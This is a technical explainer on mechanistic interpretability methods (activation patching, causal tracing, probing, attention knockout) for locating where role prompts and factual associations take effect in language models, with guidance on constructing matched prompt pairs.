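# Early-layer interventions for locating where a behavioural frame is set in instruction-tuned language models

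## Behavioural frames, the residual stream and what an intervention tests

A behavioural frame is the part of a prompt that sets how a language model should act or judge, such as a role, a task, a system instruction or a slant. The rest of the prompt is the content the model acts on. Changing the frame while keeping the content fixed often changes the model's behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings, look for where in the network the frame has this effect. They overwrite or delete some of the model's activations, the vectors it computes between prompt and output, and check how the answer changes. An early-layer intervention does this in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Nearly all of this work uses open models of modest size, since the experimenter needs access to every activation.

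In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) asked Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, each of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions under two system prompts that differ in a single token: "You are a good student." and "You are a bad student." The model answered 6,834 questions correctly under both prompts and 6,691 wrongly under both. It answered 272 correctly only under the "good student" prompt and 245 correctly only under the "bad student" prompt.

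So the role word has little effect on accuracy, and some of those flips are probably near-ties that any change of wording would flip. Swapping "good" for its near-synonym "sharp" changed the answers to 143 questions. Still, in each of the 272 cases, the same model gives a different letter for the same exam question after a single word changes. We can therefore ask where between the word and the letter the difference is established.

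### From the role word to the answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding, and passes the whole row of vectors through a stack of layers, 16 of them in Llama 3.2 1B. Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network). Neither block replaces the vector at a position; each adds its output to it. The running total is the residual stream. In the account of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, which leaves out biases and normalisation, it obeys

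x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where x(i, ℓ) is the stream at token position i after layer ℓ, and a and m are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final prompt token into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. That final prompt token is the answer position. In the student prompts it is the "is" of "The best answer is", a phrase that Poonia and Jain placed at the start of the model's reply so that the next token would be A, B, C or D.

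An MLP block computes its output for a position from the vector at that position alone. Only attention moves information between positions. An attention head assigns weights to the available tokens, takes a weighted sum of information from their streams and adds the result to the stream of the current token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers, and points out that information, once added, persists until a later layer actively deletes it. The paper's analysis covers attention-only toy models with at most two layers, but larger models share the additive structure. This makes a frame harder to locate, because the trace of "good" can remain at its own position through every later layer, long after the rest of the model has stopped using it.

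In attention, a causal mask gives every later token a weight of zero, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Chat models, which developers have tuned to follow instructions, receive their prompts in a fixed layout called the chat template. Special marker tokens divide the text into a system turn, a user turn and the assistant's reply, with the system turn first.

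Some facts follow from the causal mask and the prompt template before any experiment. Everything before the role word is identical in the two runs, so the activations there are identical too. The state at the role word cannot depend on the exam question, which comes later, so anything the model computes there about good students is the same for algebra and law. The states at the question tokens, however, can depend on the role. The two prompts differ in one token, the frame token, so at the embeddings the runs differ only at that position. At the output, only the difference at the answer position matters. An intervention is meant to locate the difference between those two points.

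### Patching, ablation and probing

The main tool is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the source run, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations. In the receiving run, the experimenter runs the model on the other prompt, overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one, and lets the remaining computation proceed from there. If the saved activation comes from the good-student prompt and the model's answer to the bad-student prompt moves towards the correct letter, the activation carried something that matters to the difference. Repeating this for each layer and position gives a map of where patching changes the answer.

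Copying activations in opposite directions tests different things. The clean prompt is the one that produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is its counterpart. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain it. Information can travel by parallel routes, so an activation may pass one test and fail the other.

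Ablation removes information by replacing an activation with zeros, an average over many prompts or a value from some other prompt. The experimenter then checks whether the model's behaviour degrades. An activation at the role word may encode that the text is English, that the sentence assigns a role, that the role is a student's and that the student is a good one. Zeroing the activation removes all of this information, whereas patching in the activation from the bad-student prompt changes only the last part. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

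A patch traces only the difference between its two prompts and does not detect what they share. The good/bad comparison would therefore not reveal components that respond to the presence of a role rather than to which role it is. Finding those components requires a different pair, for instance a student against the "helpful assistant" that Poonia and Jain used as their neutral baseline.

Probing is easier than intervening. A researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the prompt from the activations at one layer. If a probe can tell the good student from the bad one at layer 5, the activations at that layer contain the information that distinguishes them. But the probe is separate from the model, so its success does not show that the model relies on this information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this disconnect as a main limitation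 of the method. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used a synthetic task to show that networks encode some properties they do not need for the task.

The clearest case for behavioural frames comes from moral judgment. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), a workshop paper, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B with its base model, the pretrained network before instruction tuning. They wrote sympathetic and condemning versions of 100 moral dilemmas, and trained probes at the answer position to tell the versions apart. The best probe reached an accuracy of 0.97 in the tuned model and 0.92 in the base model. But changing the framing shifted the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits by 12.18 in the tuned model and by 0.04 in the base model, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone who saw only the probe results would have concluded that the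 frame works in much the same way in both models.

Probes can also succeed from the prompt's wording alone. Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, rewrote 653 requests for support under several framings and predicted the style of the model's response from its hidden states. Their probes still scored between about 0.72 and 0.83 on a framing absent from training, against 0.5 for chance. But a classifier given only weighted counts of the prompt's words and word pairs accounted for a substantial part of the signal. Such a result is also hard to use for locating anything, because the hidden states came from the last token of the finished response, after the model had already written the behaviour that the probe was predicting.

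Probes are still useful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sensibly suggests using them to generate hypotheses about which activations matter, then testing those hypotheses with interventions.

### Five meanings of "where the frame is set"

Even with the right tool, "the frame is set at layer 3" could mean several things, and experiments that seem to contradict one another have often tested different meanings.

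| Sense of "set" | What it means for the student prompts | Intervention that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | The word "good" or "bad" is in the prompt | Swapping the word or its embedding |
| Enriched | The state at the role word comes to hold more than the word's identity | Patching or ablating MLP outputs at that position, layer by layer |
| Summarised | A later token, such as the full stop, holds the gist of the role | Patching the residual stream at that token alone |
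| Delivered | Information about the role reaches the answer position | Patching the stream at the answer position, or blocking its attention to earlier tokens |
| Used | The output computation turns that information into a different letter | Patching or ablating the late components that act directly on the logits |

Patching the embedding of the one differing token makes the bad student's run identical to the good student's, so the behaviour returns in full by construction. This is useful only as a check on the code, because it shows that the information distinguishing the two prompts is present, which is already known.

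Poonia and Jain conclude from several experiments that early MLP blocks turn the role word into a richer, persona-specific representation. When they patched the output of whole MLP blocks, the largest effects were in layers 1 to 3 of 16. When they patched only at the role word, the first MLP block had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position, and the effect faded quickly in the layers after it. They also measured each block's direct effect, the part that reaches the model's output without passing through later layers, and found one only in MLP blocks near the end of the network. The early blocks therefore affect the model's output through later layers.

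That may well be right, but the patch alone does not establish it. At the first layer, the MLP block's input contains little more than the word itself and what one round of attention has added, so replacing the block's output is close to replacing the word. To show enrichment, we also want evidence of content that the word alone lacks. Geva and colleagues found such evidence for the subjects of factual sentences, whose states came to encode many related terms over successive layers.

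Summaries at later tokens are easier to isolate, because the token that holds the summary often means nothing by itself. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment on short stories about people's moods. Patching a whole emotive phrase changed the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the part before the comma changed it by 38%, and patching only the comma changed it by 37%, so the comma carried about as much information as the words before it.

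Instructions behave in a similar way to sentiment, although sentiment is content rather than a frame. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, used pairs of tasks with identical queries, such as giving the comparative or the antonym of the same adjective. They copied the residual stream at the instruction's last token, always a punctuation mark, onto a filler token before the query in a prompt with no instruction. The correct answer still rose in the model's ranking. A state that can carry a task in this way is an instruction vector. The model processes the instruction before it reaches the query, rather than working out both together, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues call eager processing.

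A patch at the answer position tests only whether a frame has reached that position, which is a separate question from where the frame was set. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such patches to study how cues about a user's identity affect the reply. It patches this position because attention in earlier layers has already mixed information from the entire prompt into it. This choice also avoids having to align prompts of unequal length. But because the information is already mixed, the patch cannot show whether the cue came directly from the identity words or through a summary. Attention knockout, the method of Geva and colleagues, helps here because it tests where information travels, while patching tests where it is held. It blocks the answer position from attending to chosen tokens over a few layers.

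Use is the sense most often mistaken for the others. *Framing Matters* (2026) applies the logit lens, which converts the stream at an intermediate layer into logits as though the model ended there, to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Differences due to framing appear mostly in the final five layers, and the paper infers that framing leaves the intermediate representations unaltered. This does not follow, because the logit lens registers information only once it points towards particular output tokens and misses a frame represented in some other direction. In the tuned Gemma model of *Decoded but Unused*, the lens showed almost no difference between framings over the first 20 of 34 layers, while probes separated them at every layer. Patching the answer position at layer 20 then recovered between 0.52 and 0.89 of the natural gap in judgment, depending on the direction of patching. The stream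 therefore already held the information in a form the model could use at about the layer where the lens began to register it.

Early-layer interventions suit the senses that concern the frame's own region of the prompt (presence, enrichment and, with some reservation, summary). At layer 2 of 16, attention has had few chances to copy anything out of the system prompt, so overwriting the system prompt's states replaces nearly all the information the model has about the frame. By layer 12 there may be copies elsewhere, and the same overwriting may have little effect even though those states still carry the frame. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports this shift in models that include OLMo-2-13B. For simple sentences about who saw whom, patches work at the subject noun in early layers and at the final token in late ones. An early patch at the answer position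 will usually have no effect, because information about the frame has not yet reached that position.

However, summaries may take longer to form. In the 16-layer OLMo-2 1B, Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that layers 3 and 7 together were one of the most effective combinations for a question about whether an animal can fly, and layer 7 is past the first third of the model. A patch at any depth also carries forward everything the source run computed before that point, and the later layers then act on it. If a patch at layer 1 restores the good student's answer, the later layers were able to build that answer from what layer 1 supplied, but this doesn't show that layer 1 determined the answer letter.

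## How factual recall was traced to early and middle layers

Much of the method for early-layer interventions comes from studies of factual recall, and later corrections to those studies also apply to work on frames. GPT-2 XL, a base model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, continues the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt gives a subject and a relation, and the model supplies the object. Since "Seattle" doesn't appear in the prompt, it must come from the model's weights.

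### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the internal states through which the model recalls such a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves the state at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle".
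3. In the restoration run, the noise stays in place, but the experimenter patches in the clean state at one token i and one layer ℓ.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability that its restoration gives back to the correct object o:

IE(i, ℓ) = P(o | noise, clean state at i and ℓ) − P(o | noise)

If this effect is large, the clean state carries enough information about the Space Needle for the rest of the network to output "Seattle", even though many other states are still corrupted. Meng and colleagues computed the effect for every token and layer and averaged it over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly.

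The noise has to be strong for this to work. They set it at three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings and drew ten samples for each prompt, which cut the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.5%. With noise of about one standard deviation, the clean and corrupted runs differed so little that the effect of any single state was barely detectable.

The resulting map has two regions of strong effects. The late site is at the answer position in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model's output is computed from there. The early site is at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle"). Restoring a single state there at layer 15, counting from 0, raised the probability of the correct object by 8.7 percentage points on average, a little under half of what the noise had removed.

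The site is early only relative to the answer position. Layer 15 is about a third of the way through the 48-layer network, and Meng and colleagues refer to middle layers. The average also does not show how facts differed. When they picked the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each fact, the probability rose by about 11 points. For some facts, that token was not decisive. GPT-2 XL identified the maker of Windows Media Player from the word "Windows", and its answer for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric did not depend on "Electric".

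### The role of the MLP blocks

A restored state contains everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so restoring it does not show whether MLP or attention blocks matter. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of the two kinds of block separately. Restoring a single block usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the average probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, with the best window centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the answer position, where restoring attention outputs in a window centred on layer 32 raised the average probability from 8.5% to 16.5%.

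They then tested whether the early states work through the MLP blocks. Restoring the clean state at layer 5 of the last subject token, for example, also gives the later MLP blocks at that token cleaner input, and the recovery may be due to their cleaner output. So Meng and colleagues repeated the restorations with the MLP outputs at that token frozen at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention outputs instead produced no such pattern. The MLP blocks between these two groups of layers therefore add something the answer needs, and once it is in the residual stream, the later MLP blocks at that token matter little.

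They therefore proposed that middle-layer MLP blocks take in a representation of the subject and add memorised properties of it, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt.

### Subject enrichment and attribute extraction

Geva and colleagues traced the information further in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly completed facts for each model. Their method, attention knockout, extends the causal mask, which adds minus infinity to the score for each forbidden pair of positions before the scores become weights. Attention knockout does the same to another pair, such as the answer position and the subject, in every head of a layer.

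Blocking one layer is rarely enough, because the same information can cross between tokens in a neighbouring layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. This still does not stop information that crossed before the first blocked layer, or that another token has already picked up.

Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the answer position before the subject does. With all but one of the subject tokens blocked, the prediction usually survived if the visible token was the last one, but the probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if it was any other. This result, obtained without adding noise, supports the choice of the last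 subject token in causal tracing.

Geva and colleagues examined what the last subject token holds by the time the answer position attends to it. They converted its state at each layer into vocabulary scores, as the logit lens does, and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's embeddings. Zeroing ten consecutive MLP outputs in the early layers reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

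This process, subject enrichment, brings in many attributes at once, most of them irrelevant to the question. When the subject comes first in the sentence, the process can hardly select only the relevant ones, because the causal mask prevents the state at "Needle" from depending on "is in downtown".

The model then has to select one attribute at the answer position. In 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block added to the answer position a vector whose top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. For MLP blocks, the figure was 31.3%. When attention added the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention did more than copy the most prominent attribute. Blocking attention to the subject tokens reduced the attention figure from 68.2% to 30.2%.

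Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues fed later attention blocks the subject's states from early layers, before enrichment had finished, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

These results complicate the proposal that MLP blocks store facts and attention only moves them. In about 30% of the extraction events, a single head's weights already linked a subject token to the attribute, such as "iPod" to "Apple", mostly in layers 24 to 45. This evidence calls for some caution because reading states and weights through the vocabulary is only an approximation, and a poor one in early layers. The zeroing and blocking experiments provide stronger evidence, although they also use vocabulary scores to measure the result.

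### Replacing the noise with another subject

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the early-site result depends on corrupting the prompt with noise. As an alternative to noise, they built 145 pairs of prompts with matched subjects, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and used the second prompt of each pair for the corrupted run. In GPT-2 XL, they restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time, under each type of corruption.

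The expected peak near layer 16 appeared with noise but barely stood out with replacement. Over a range of window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, and the gap appeared in both probabilities and logit differences.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more damage than intended. Embeddings with large random components are unlike those the model was trained on, and the layers that receive them may stop working normally. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from a different task in a smaller model, GPT-2 small: completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain heads at the answer position normally give 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". After Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the same heads divided their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". When they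 instead replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads showed their usual attention pattern with the two names swapped.

The two curves may also differ partly for the simpler reason that they measure different things, in which case neither needs to be wrong. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so with replacement, the effect of restoring an MLP output reflects only information that distinguishes Paris from Rome. With noise, it also reflects information that the sentence is about a landmark. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

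They also tested the effect of restoring several layers together. Patching one MLP layer at a time gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. Patching windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums of the corresponding single-layer effects. Restoring a window may block corrupted information from entering between the restored layers, or the layers may together produce an effect that none produces alone. Either way, the MLP peak that Meng and colleagues centred on layer 17 reflects the joint effect of restoring ten layers and is little evidence about layer 17 itself.

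After these corrections, the early site's token position looks more secure than its layer depth. The knockout experiments independently point to the last subject token. The impression that factual recall depends on a narrow band of MLP layers comes largely from the use of strong noise and wide windows.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues also used model editing to argue for the early site. They developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model outputs a new fact, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. Edits at around the 18th layer, inside the region that causal tracing had identified, carried over best to rephrased prompts. This agreement seemed to confirm that the region stores the facts.

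However, this was an agreement between averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and layer they computed the fraction of the lost probability that restoration recovered. They also used ROME to write a false object into that layer and scored the edit as

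rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the model's probability for the false object. They then used linear regression to see what predicts the score:

| Predictor of edit success | Share of variance explained (R²) |
| --- | --- |
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once we know which layer was edited, the tracing result barely helps predict whether the edit will succeed. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). Tracing placed many facts at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 changed them easily.

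This test may leave tracing little to explain, because ROME's average score was above 96% at the tested layers other than the last. The figure of 0.947 therefore probably reflects mainly the last layer's failure. But Hase and colleagues obtained similar results when they scored the edits on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance.

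Their explanation is that information about a fact accumulates over many layers, and a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing shows where the model carries the information during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the output. The same distinction applies to frames. If patching places a role at layer 3, layer 3 may still be a poor place to change it, and changing it successfully at layer 10 does not prove that the model represents it there.

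### Replications on newer models

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are base models that predate chat assistants, whereas most studies of frames use instruction-tuned models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They again found an early site at the last subject token, due mainly to MLP blocks, and a late site at the answer position, due mainly to attention.

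Park and Jo found the same early site in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens and have no causal mask. A causal mask therefore cannot explain the site's importance in LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, though it might in GPT-style models, where the last subject token is the first position that can attend to the whole name. Dream is weaker evidence because its training started from Qwen's weights. The peaks in the diffusion models were lower and more spread out, though. Park and Jo's editing results agree with those of Hase and colleagues. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced site, so Park and Jo chose their edit layers by trying them.

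The role of the MLP blocks seems to vary more between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models and found the early-MLP pattern in the GPT and Llama families. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, both with 28 layers, restoring early attention at the last subject token had a larger effect than restoring early MLPs, and this effect was concentrated in the fourth layer.

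The two kinds of test disagreed. In the severing test, Choe and colleagues restored the states but put corrupted attention outputs back in. The effect barely fell, which is unexpected if attention was responsible for it. They attribute the disagreement to the severing test, and report that zeroing the blocks' outputs supports the attention account. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Park and Jo found that MLP blocks still dominated and early attention was secondary. Meng and colleagues had already noticed more early attention in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. It would therefore be unwise to assume, without checking, that MLP blocks build the early representation in a given model.

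*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports the same broad pattern for questions with several correct answers, with MLP blocks dominating in early layers at the subject and attention at the last token peaking in the middle layers.

Park and Jo corrupted the subject with noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, and so did Choe and colleagues. These replications therefore show that the early site reappears in newer models under the original method, but not how sharp it would be with matched subjects.

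### From facts to frames

To complete the Space Needle prompt, the model has to retrieve "Seattle" from its weights, and restoring early MLP outputs helps because those blocks do part of the retrieval. Poonia and Jain's student prompts already contain the deciding words, "good" and "bad". A strong effect at an early MLP block is therefore weaker evidence of retrieval for a frame than for a fact.

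The two also differ in what an early state can contain. The state at "Needle" can contain the answer itself, so a later head only has to select it. The state at "good" comes before the exam question, so it can contain at most a condition that later layers apply to that question.

A frame resembles the relation in a factual prompt more than it resembles the subject, because "is in downtown" specifies what the model should do with "The Space Needle", much as an instruction specifies what it should do with a query. Geva and colleagues found that the states at relation tokens were usable very early, with most of the gain coming in the first layer, and that information from these tokens reached the answer position before information from the subject did. A frame might follow the same course, but this is a guess, since the relation in these prompts is a few words next to the answer position, while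 a system prompt can be long and far from it.

*PRISM Edit* (2026) extends causal tracing in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 500 facts that depend on a time given in the prompt, and separates the time's contribution from the subject's. This design would suit frames well because a time, like a role, comes from the prompt and changes which answer is right. For a frame, one would corrupt the frame and the content in separate runs and compare the two maps. The pair of student prompts is already a matched replacement, so we should expect its peaks to resemble those of Zhang and Nanda more than the sharp peaks in the original traces.

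Attention knockout can also be used to study behavioural frames, provided the first token of the input stays visible. In GPT-style models, blocking attention to that token damages the prediction whatever the token is. When Geva and colleagues left it visible, the largest effect of blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, and the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J shrank from about 20% to under 5%. A system prompt comes at the beginning of the input, so an experimenter who blocks all of it will overestimate how much the answer position takes from the frame.

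## Building the pair of prompts and choosing the measure

The two student prompts line up token for token. Most frames do not come in such tidy pairs, so much of the work in a patching experiment comes before the first patch. The steps run in this order:

1. Run both prompts unpatched and confirm that the model follows both frames.
2. Edit the pair until only the frame differs.
3. Match the token counts, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.
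4. Write out the chat template in full and keep it fixed.
5. Choose the direction of patching and a measure, and record the measure's clean and corrupted values.
6. Patch.

### Checking that the model follows both frames

If one of the frames has no effect on the model, both runs end in the same behaviour and a patch has nothing to restore, so experimenters filter their prompts. Poonia and Jain patched only on questions that the model answered correctly under the first persona and wrongly under the second. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of how models cite retrieved documents, keeps only pairs whose two runs clearly favour opposite tokens at the final step.

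The filter also limits what the result can show. In one of Poonia and Jain's comparisons, the model was right on 262 questions only as the neutral "helpful assistant" and on 227 only as an "Asian student". They patched activations from the neutral run into the 262, saw the answers improve, and took this as a sign that the patched components introduce bias when a persona is present. But they had chosen those questions because the neutral prompt gets them right, so its activations were almost certain to help. A test for bias would also patch the 227 in the opposite direction and check whether the persona's activations help just as much.

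### Changing only the frame

Paired prompts can easily differ in small, unintended ways. Poonia and Jain's template reads "You are a" or "You are an", depending on the next word, so swapping "Asian" for "Yellow" also changes the article. This happens in four of their ten pairs. In the two pairs with the neutral baseline, "assistant" also becomes "student". The good/bad pair has neither problem. The change of article probably matters little, but patching only the role word doesn't correct it, and it is easy to avoid by choosing words that take the same article.

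Two words of similar length may also split into different numbers of tokens. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which replaces real drug names with invented ones, keeps a set of prompts only if both the names and the full prompts have identical token counts. A further filter on the size of the behavioural difference left 168 sets. One should check token counts with the tokenizer of the model under study, because a pair that matches in Llama may not match in Qwen.

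The chat template needs the same care. Some templates insert a default system message when the user supplies none, and models with a switchable reasoning mode add or omit tokens depending on the setting. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Qwen3-4B without a reasoning mode, partly because all its computation before the answer stays inside a fixed prompt. It is safest to print the exact token list for both prompts and compare them line by line.

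### When one prompt has no system message

Suppose the clean prompt has a system message that tells the model to answer as a pirate, and the corrupted prompt begins directly with the user's question. The question then starts later in the clean prompt. Position 12 may hold "pirate" in the clean prompt and a word of the question in the corrupted one, so patching by position number would copy the activation for one word onto the other. Some of the system tokens also have no counterpart in the corrupted prompt. Even a patch that works would mix two effects, because the prompts differ both in whether they have a system turn and in whether they ask for a pirate.

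The usual remedy is a neutral filler frame, a system message of equal length that gives no particular instruction. Both prompts then have a system turn, and each token position in one has a counterpart in the other. But no filler is entirely neutral. "You are a helpful assistant" also assigns a role, perhaps the one most familiar from chat training, so the patch compares a pirate frame with an assistant frame rather than with no frame.

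Padding tokens carry less meaning but can disturb the model. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of distilled DeepSeek R1 models, pads each segment of the shorter prompt and warns that this can change the predicted answer. It discards samples whose logit difference exceeds 5 in absolute value after padding. That removes extreme cases, but comparing each answer before and after padding would check more directly whether padding changed it.

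A second remedy is to patch only the positions that both prompts share, matching the user's turn token by token from the end of the prompt. This can show when the frame reaches the question or the answer position. It works poorly for early layers, because the shared positions still hold little of the frame there and the system tokens, which hold most of it, are not patched. The direction of patching also matters. If we copy question states from the run without a system message into the run with one, later layers can still get the frame from the system tokens, so a state that normally carries the frame may look unnecessary.

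Averaging over paraphrases addresses a different weakness, which is that one pair may owe its result to an accident of wording. The experimenter writes several pirate prompts and several neutral ones, patches each pair and averages the scores. The pairs will differ in length from one another, so the experimenter needs a way to combine them. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe three:

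- With full alignment, every prompt comes from one template and each position means the same thing throughout.
- With partial alignment, a few key tokens have fixed roles in every prompt, and the analysis uses only those.
- With a schema, the experimenter labels spans such as "role" and "question" and adds up the effects within each span.

A schema combines results across pairs. It does not align the two prompts inside a pair, which still need equal lengths or a filler.

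Summing effects over all positions without such labels can hide them, because the effects of a component that helps at one position and hurts at another may sum to nearly zero. Haklay and colleagues ranked connections between components in GPT-2 small by signed sums over positions and then by sums of absolute values. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, whereas rankings made by one method on different subsets of the data differed by 3.9%.

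For most frames, the best second prompt replaces the frame with neutral filler of equal length, tried in several paraphrases. Patching the positions the two prompts share can then trace the frame into later layers.

### The pair decides what the patch locates

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show that what patching locates depends on the second prompt. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the processing of the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the processing of the language, even if the model uses the same components to recall the fact in both languages. If the two prompts end in "the city of" and "the country of", patching locates the choice of which attribute to recall.

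The same holds for frames:

| Change to the prompt | Example | What a patch traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role word | "You are a good student." / "You are a bad student." | Which kind of student the model should be |
| Tone | "Kindly choose the best answer." / "Just choose the best answer." | The politeness of the request |
| Language | "You are a good student." / "Tu es un bon élève." | The language of the system message |

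It would be a mistake to report the results of all three pairs together as "where the system prompt takes effect", even though each pair changes the system message. The pairs may also need different measures. The French and English prompts specify the same role, so the model may well output the same letter under both, and the difference would show only in something like the language of a free reply. The two prompts will probably also differ in token count.

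Even within one task, the choice of which words to change affects which components patching detects. Zhang and Nanda tested this on their John-and-Mary sentence, where three attention heads copy the correct name to the output. Patching detected one of the three heads when they replaced the second "John", but almost every version of patching detected all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

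Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompt changes while exploring, since these help show what each component tracks. They recommend a wide range of changes when confirming a proposed mechanism. For a role prompt, one might first swap "good" for "bad", then test whether the same positions and layers matter when swapping "good" for "dull" and when changing the occupation.

### Denoising and noising in AND and OR circuits

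Denoising and noising can give different answers about the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a small imaginary circuit in which components A and B feed a component C, and only C affects the output. In an AND circuit, C needs both inputs. In an OR circuit, either is enough. With 1 for the clean state and 0 for the corrupted one, the table shows what happens to C when we patch A alone:

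| Run | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising A (clean A in the corrupted run) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising A (corrupted A in the clean run) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

We compare the denoising row with the corrupted run and the noising row with the clean run. In the AND circuit, denoising A leaves C at 0 and so misses A, while noising A turns C off and so detects it. In the OR circuit, denoising detects A, but noising misses it because B alone keeps C on.

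A frame can produce both OR and AND circuits. If the role word and the full stop after it each hold a usable copy of the role, they form an OR circuit, and noising either one alone may do nothing. If a later head needs information from both tokens, they form an AND circuit, and denoising either one alone may do nothing. Denoising one input misses an AND circuit only when more than one of its inputs depends on the frame. A component that combines the role with the exam question is less of a problem, because the question is the same in both runs and that input is in effect always clean.

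Many real cases are neither AND nor OR. In the mood stories described earlier, the comma and the words before it each accounted for about half of the whole phrase's effect. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this pattern an ADDER gate because each input contributes its own share, and they show that it can be detected by both noising and denoising. They searched GPT-2 small in both directions on the John-and-Mary task and labelled connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

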